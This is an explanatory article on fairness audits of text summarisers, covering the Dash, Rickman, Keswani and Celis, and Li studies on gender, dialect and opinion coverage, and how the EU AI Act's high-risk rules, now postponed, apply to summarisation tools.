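$V$ is the whole collection of tweets, and $Z_g$ is the set of tweets by group $g$. The first term rewards tweets that resemble many others. For the second term, the program sorts similar tweets into clusters $P_k$, and $r_j$ is the average similarity of tweet $j$ to the collection. The square root discourages repetition because the second of two equally typical tweets from a cluster adds only 41% as much as the first.

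Without quotas, this formula picked 37 tweets by women and 13 by men for Claritin, which is more lopsided than any of the eight existing summarisers. With quotas, the counts were right by construction, and the ROUGE-1 scores went up:

| Collection | No quotas | Equal quotas | Proportional quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claritin | 54.5 | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| #MeToo | 56.9 | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| Election | 46.0 | 46.7 | 49.0 |

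Dash and colleagues suggest that the three annotators who wrote the reference summaries had roughly kept the groups' proportions without being asked. If so, the gain partly reflects those annotators' preferences.

The program needs to know who belongs to which group. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the #MeToo authors, summaries with equal quotas contained an average of 29 tweets by women and 21 by men. A quota also ignores what people say. If one group agrees on everything and the other holds ten different opinions, equal quotas repeat the first group's view 25 times and may leave out some of the second group's. Dash and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether a summary should represent groups or opinions.

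### The same care record for a man and a woman

The tweets by men and women differed in length, vocabulary and opinion, so any of these could explain a gap between the groups. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, avoided this problem by changing only the gender in each text.

The texts were social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs, from the records of a London council. Rickman left out any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because changing the pronouns would not give a comparable case. Llama 3 first copied each text, making few corrections beyond spelling and punctuation, and then rewrote the copy with the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" in "her one-bedroom flat" became "Mr Smith" in "his one-bedroom flat". A program then discarded every pair whose versions differed in the number of sentences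 or words per sentence, not counting gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

The standard behind this design is *counterfactual fairness*. A system meets it if, for a person with gender $a$ and other characteristics $x$,

$$P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a} = y \mid A = a, X = x) = P(\hat Y_{A \leftarrow a'} = y \mid A = a, X = x)$$

for every output $y$, where $A \leftarrow a'$ means that we change the gender to $a'$ and leave everything else alone. Two summaries are rarely identical even when the same model writes both, so Rickman compared word counts and tone over the whole set.

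Four models summarised both versions of every text at six length settings, which gave 29,616 summaries. BART and T5 date from 2019, and small versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma from 2024. These are the numbers of terms on each theme for the two newer models:

| Terms about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
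| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. With BART and T5, a few words differed between the men's and women's summaries, and BART sometimes included quite different facts. In one pair, only the woman's summary said that she made unwise decisions about her care.

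Some of Gemma's differences in wording were much larger. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 times for women, typically in "complex medical history". "Text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because Gemma often began a woman's summary by saying what the text described, but began a man's by describing him directly. Gemma wrote that one man went into hospital after a fall and had treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman with the identical record had "subsequent health complications".

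This gap comes mainly from what Gemma left out or made vague for women, rather than from illnesses it invented for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a term had no basis in the source.

The significance tests on the themes treat every word as a separate observation, although six summaries of one record repeat much of the same content, so the 5% and 8% are less certain than they look. Still, the same procedure showed almost no gender difference for Llama 3, and Gemma showed similar differences on about 400 artificial care notes. Rickman expects social workers to judge women's needs as less urgent after reading such summaries, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. The result is also weak evidence about other models or other texts. Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

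### From a gap to its cause

Rickman's audit shows that gendered words changed what Gemma wrote. It doesn't show how, so a developer who wanted to correct the model would have to guess where to start.

With an additive score, the developer could calculate where a gap comes from. If $f_k$ is what feature $k$ contributes to a sentence's score $t$, the gap between the average scores of groups $A$ and $B$ is

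$$\bar t_A - \bar t_B = \sum_k \big(\bar f_{k,A} - \bar f_{k,B}\big).$$

Suppose group A's posts score 0.45 lower on average, and length accounts for 0.30 of this gap and distinctive words for 0.15 (the numbers are invented). Then the length curve is the first thing to look at.

The rule also allows predictions about people whom nobody has audited. If short posts lose points, then so will people who write briefly because they are using a second language. For some tests, one can even work out the result in advance. A scorer that uses only position, length, numbers and similar features should treat Rickman's two versions of a record almost identically, because swapping the gender hardly changes any of them. (It might change the word counts slightly, since "her" becomes "his" in some places and "him" in others.)

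A repair is also easier to check. If the developer flattens the length curve, the average gap should shrink by exactly 0.30. If they retrain the model instead, they can see whether another curve has taken over the effect of length. They would still have to count the selected posts afterwards, because a summary contains the posts with the highest scores, and the average gap doesn't determine which posts those are.

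Fixing one fault in a language model's summaries can introduce another. *When Bigger Isn't Better* found that prompts asking for a fair summary of political news improved some measures of balance for some models, but made summaries from all three model families mention fewer of the people, places and organisations in the articles. An auditor who measured only political balance would have judged some of these prompts successful and missed the omissions.

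### Readable rules that pass over a dialect

Reading a summariser's selection rule may not reveal that it is unfair. Keswani and Celis (2020), in *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, tested seven extractive summarisers, including TextRank and TF-IDF, which scores a post by the frequencies of its words. Neither has a feature for race or dialect. The test collections mixed posts in African-American English with posts in the English typical of white users. A statistical model trained with census data classified the posts by dialect.

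Chance can't explain much of the result, because each collection had 5,000 posts and each mixture was repeated 50 times. Nearly all the summarisers produced short summaries with a smaller share of African-American English posts than the source, even when those posts were the majority. Among posts containing the word "funny", 10% were in African-American English, but the share in the summaries was only 2% to 6%. For posts containing "morning", however, TextRank raised the share from 20% to at least 40%.

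Keswani and Celis suspect that features which look neutral are responsible. The African-American English posts averaged about 8 words and the others about 11, so a score that grows with length would favour the longer posts. They also point to vocabulary, with 57,000 different words in one set of posts and 258,000 in the other. But the second set had ten times as many posts, so it would have had a larger vocabulary anyway. They did not test either explanation, although with TF-IDF one could correct the scores for length and run the program again.

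TextRank's formula had been public since 2004, but only an input-output audit showed how it treated dialects. An auditor can't learn from the formula that one group writes shorter posts, and has to get that information elsewhere.

Their remedy needs no dialect labels for the posts being summarised. It uses a small control set of example posts, half from each dialect, and scores each candidate $x$ against each example $z$:

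$$\text{score}(x,z) = (1-\alpha)\,A(x) + \alpha\,\text{sim}(x,z),$$

where $A(x)$ is the original summariser's score and $\alpha$ is normally 0.5. The program then picks the best post for each example in turn. For "funny", this raised LexRank's share of African-American English from 4% to 22%, but lowered TextRank's from 6% to 4%. The repair is readable as well, and it still needed an audit.

### When one sentence speaks for many people

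When a language model writes "most guests liked the view", nobody can attribute the words to a particular guest. Researchers have therefore moved from counting authors towards measuring which opinions a summary covers, a change that *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, have a program estimate how likely it is that each source document implies each sentence of the summary. If $\bar p$ is the average over all documents and $\bar p_k$ the average over the documents of group $k$, their measure for one summary is

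$$\text{Equal Coverage} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big|\,\bar p - \bar p_k\,\big|,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and 0 is perfectly fair. Take six positive hotel reviews with an average of 0.30 and two negative ones with 0.10. The overall average is 0.25, so the measure comes to $(0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.10$.

A system that favours positive reviews in half its summaries and negative ones in the other half would score badly on every summary, yet have no overall leaning. Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, Coverage Parity, to detect overall leanings. It averages each group's differences over all the summaries before dropping their signs, so that opposite leanings cancel out. Most of the 13 models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, leaned overall towards some group in each kind of text.

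Sentences picked at random were at least as fair as every model on all five collections. On news articles for and against a claim, random sentences scored 0.018 for Equal Coverage, where lower is fairer, and the models scored 0.112 to 0.142. This may be partly because a copied sentence probably has little support outside its own article, so average coverage is low for every group and the gaps between groups are small. A summary can therefore score as fair when it covers every group equally badly.

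Later audits have looked at how well summaries represent rare opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. A model trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from participants who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. When a program picked out unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

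The random groups rule out an effect of group size, but the scoring model itself may give low marks to unusual or hesitant statements. Its agreement with individual human ratings was moderate, at a correlation of about 0.48. Summaries are also meant to leave things out, which accounts for some of the gap. One of the unusual opinions came from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha, and few readers would miss it in a summary of 1,000 people's views. An unusual argument against a tariff could matter more, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

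*When Bigger Isn't Better* (April 2026) tested 13 models on five fairness measures, and no model family did well on all of them. One measure favours summaries that give equal space to left, centre and right, while another favours those that keep the proportions of the source. If the source has seven left-leaning articles, two centrist and one right-leaning, no summary can satisfy both. Mid-sized models tended to be the fairest, whereas Li and colleagues had found that larger models were fairer in four of six families. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so their results don't give buyers a reliable basis for choosing a model by size.

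Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that prompts built around the frequency of each opinion made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. Asking a model to count opinions before summarising them may therefore help. An auditor could also check the counts against the source, though the summary may not follow them.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates a summariser mainly according to its purpose. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In the text adopted in 2024, these include helping public authorities to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and helping courts to research and interpret facts and the law. A tool that summarises news for readers is not on the list. A tool like the one Rickman tested could be, if an authority in the EU used it to allocate care. (The Act doesn't apply to a London council.)

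Article 6 contains an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for an assessment. The supplier of a summariser might well claim this exception, arguing that a social worker makes the decision. Rickman's results give reason to doubt that preparatory work is harmless. The exception also doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and summarising someone's health and behaviour is arguably profiling. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, which may make the boundary clearer.

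Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. An input-output audit could supply the information on group performance. The article does not require a readable selection rule.

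Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (SpringLex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). The right does not cover critical infrastructure, and it does not apply where other EU law already provides one. A recital, which guides interpretation, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86*). An authority could argue that a decision was not mainly based on a summary if the person who made it read the summary and then visited the applicant.

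Regulation 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many of these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The obligations for Annex III systems, including Article 13, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as some medical devices, the obligations start on 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk list, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

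Even then, a woman whose care application failed might learn only that an official had read an AI summary of her notes and judged her needs to be moderate. That could satisfy Article 86 without telling her that the summary had described her chest infection as "health complications".
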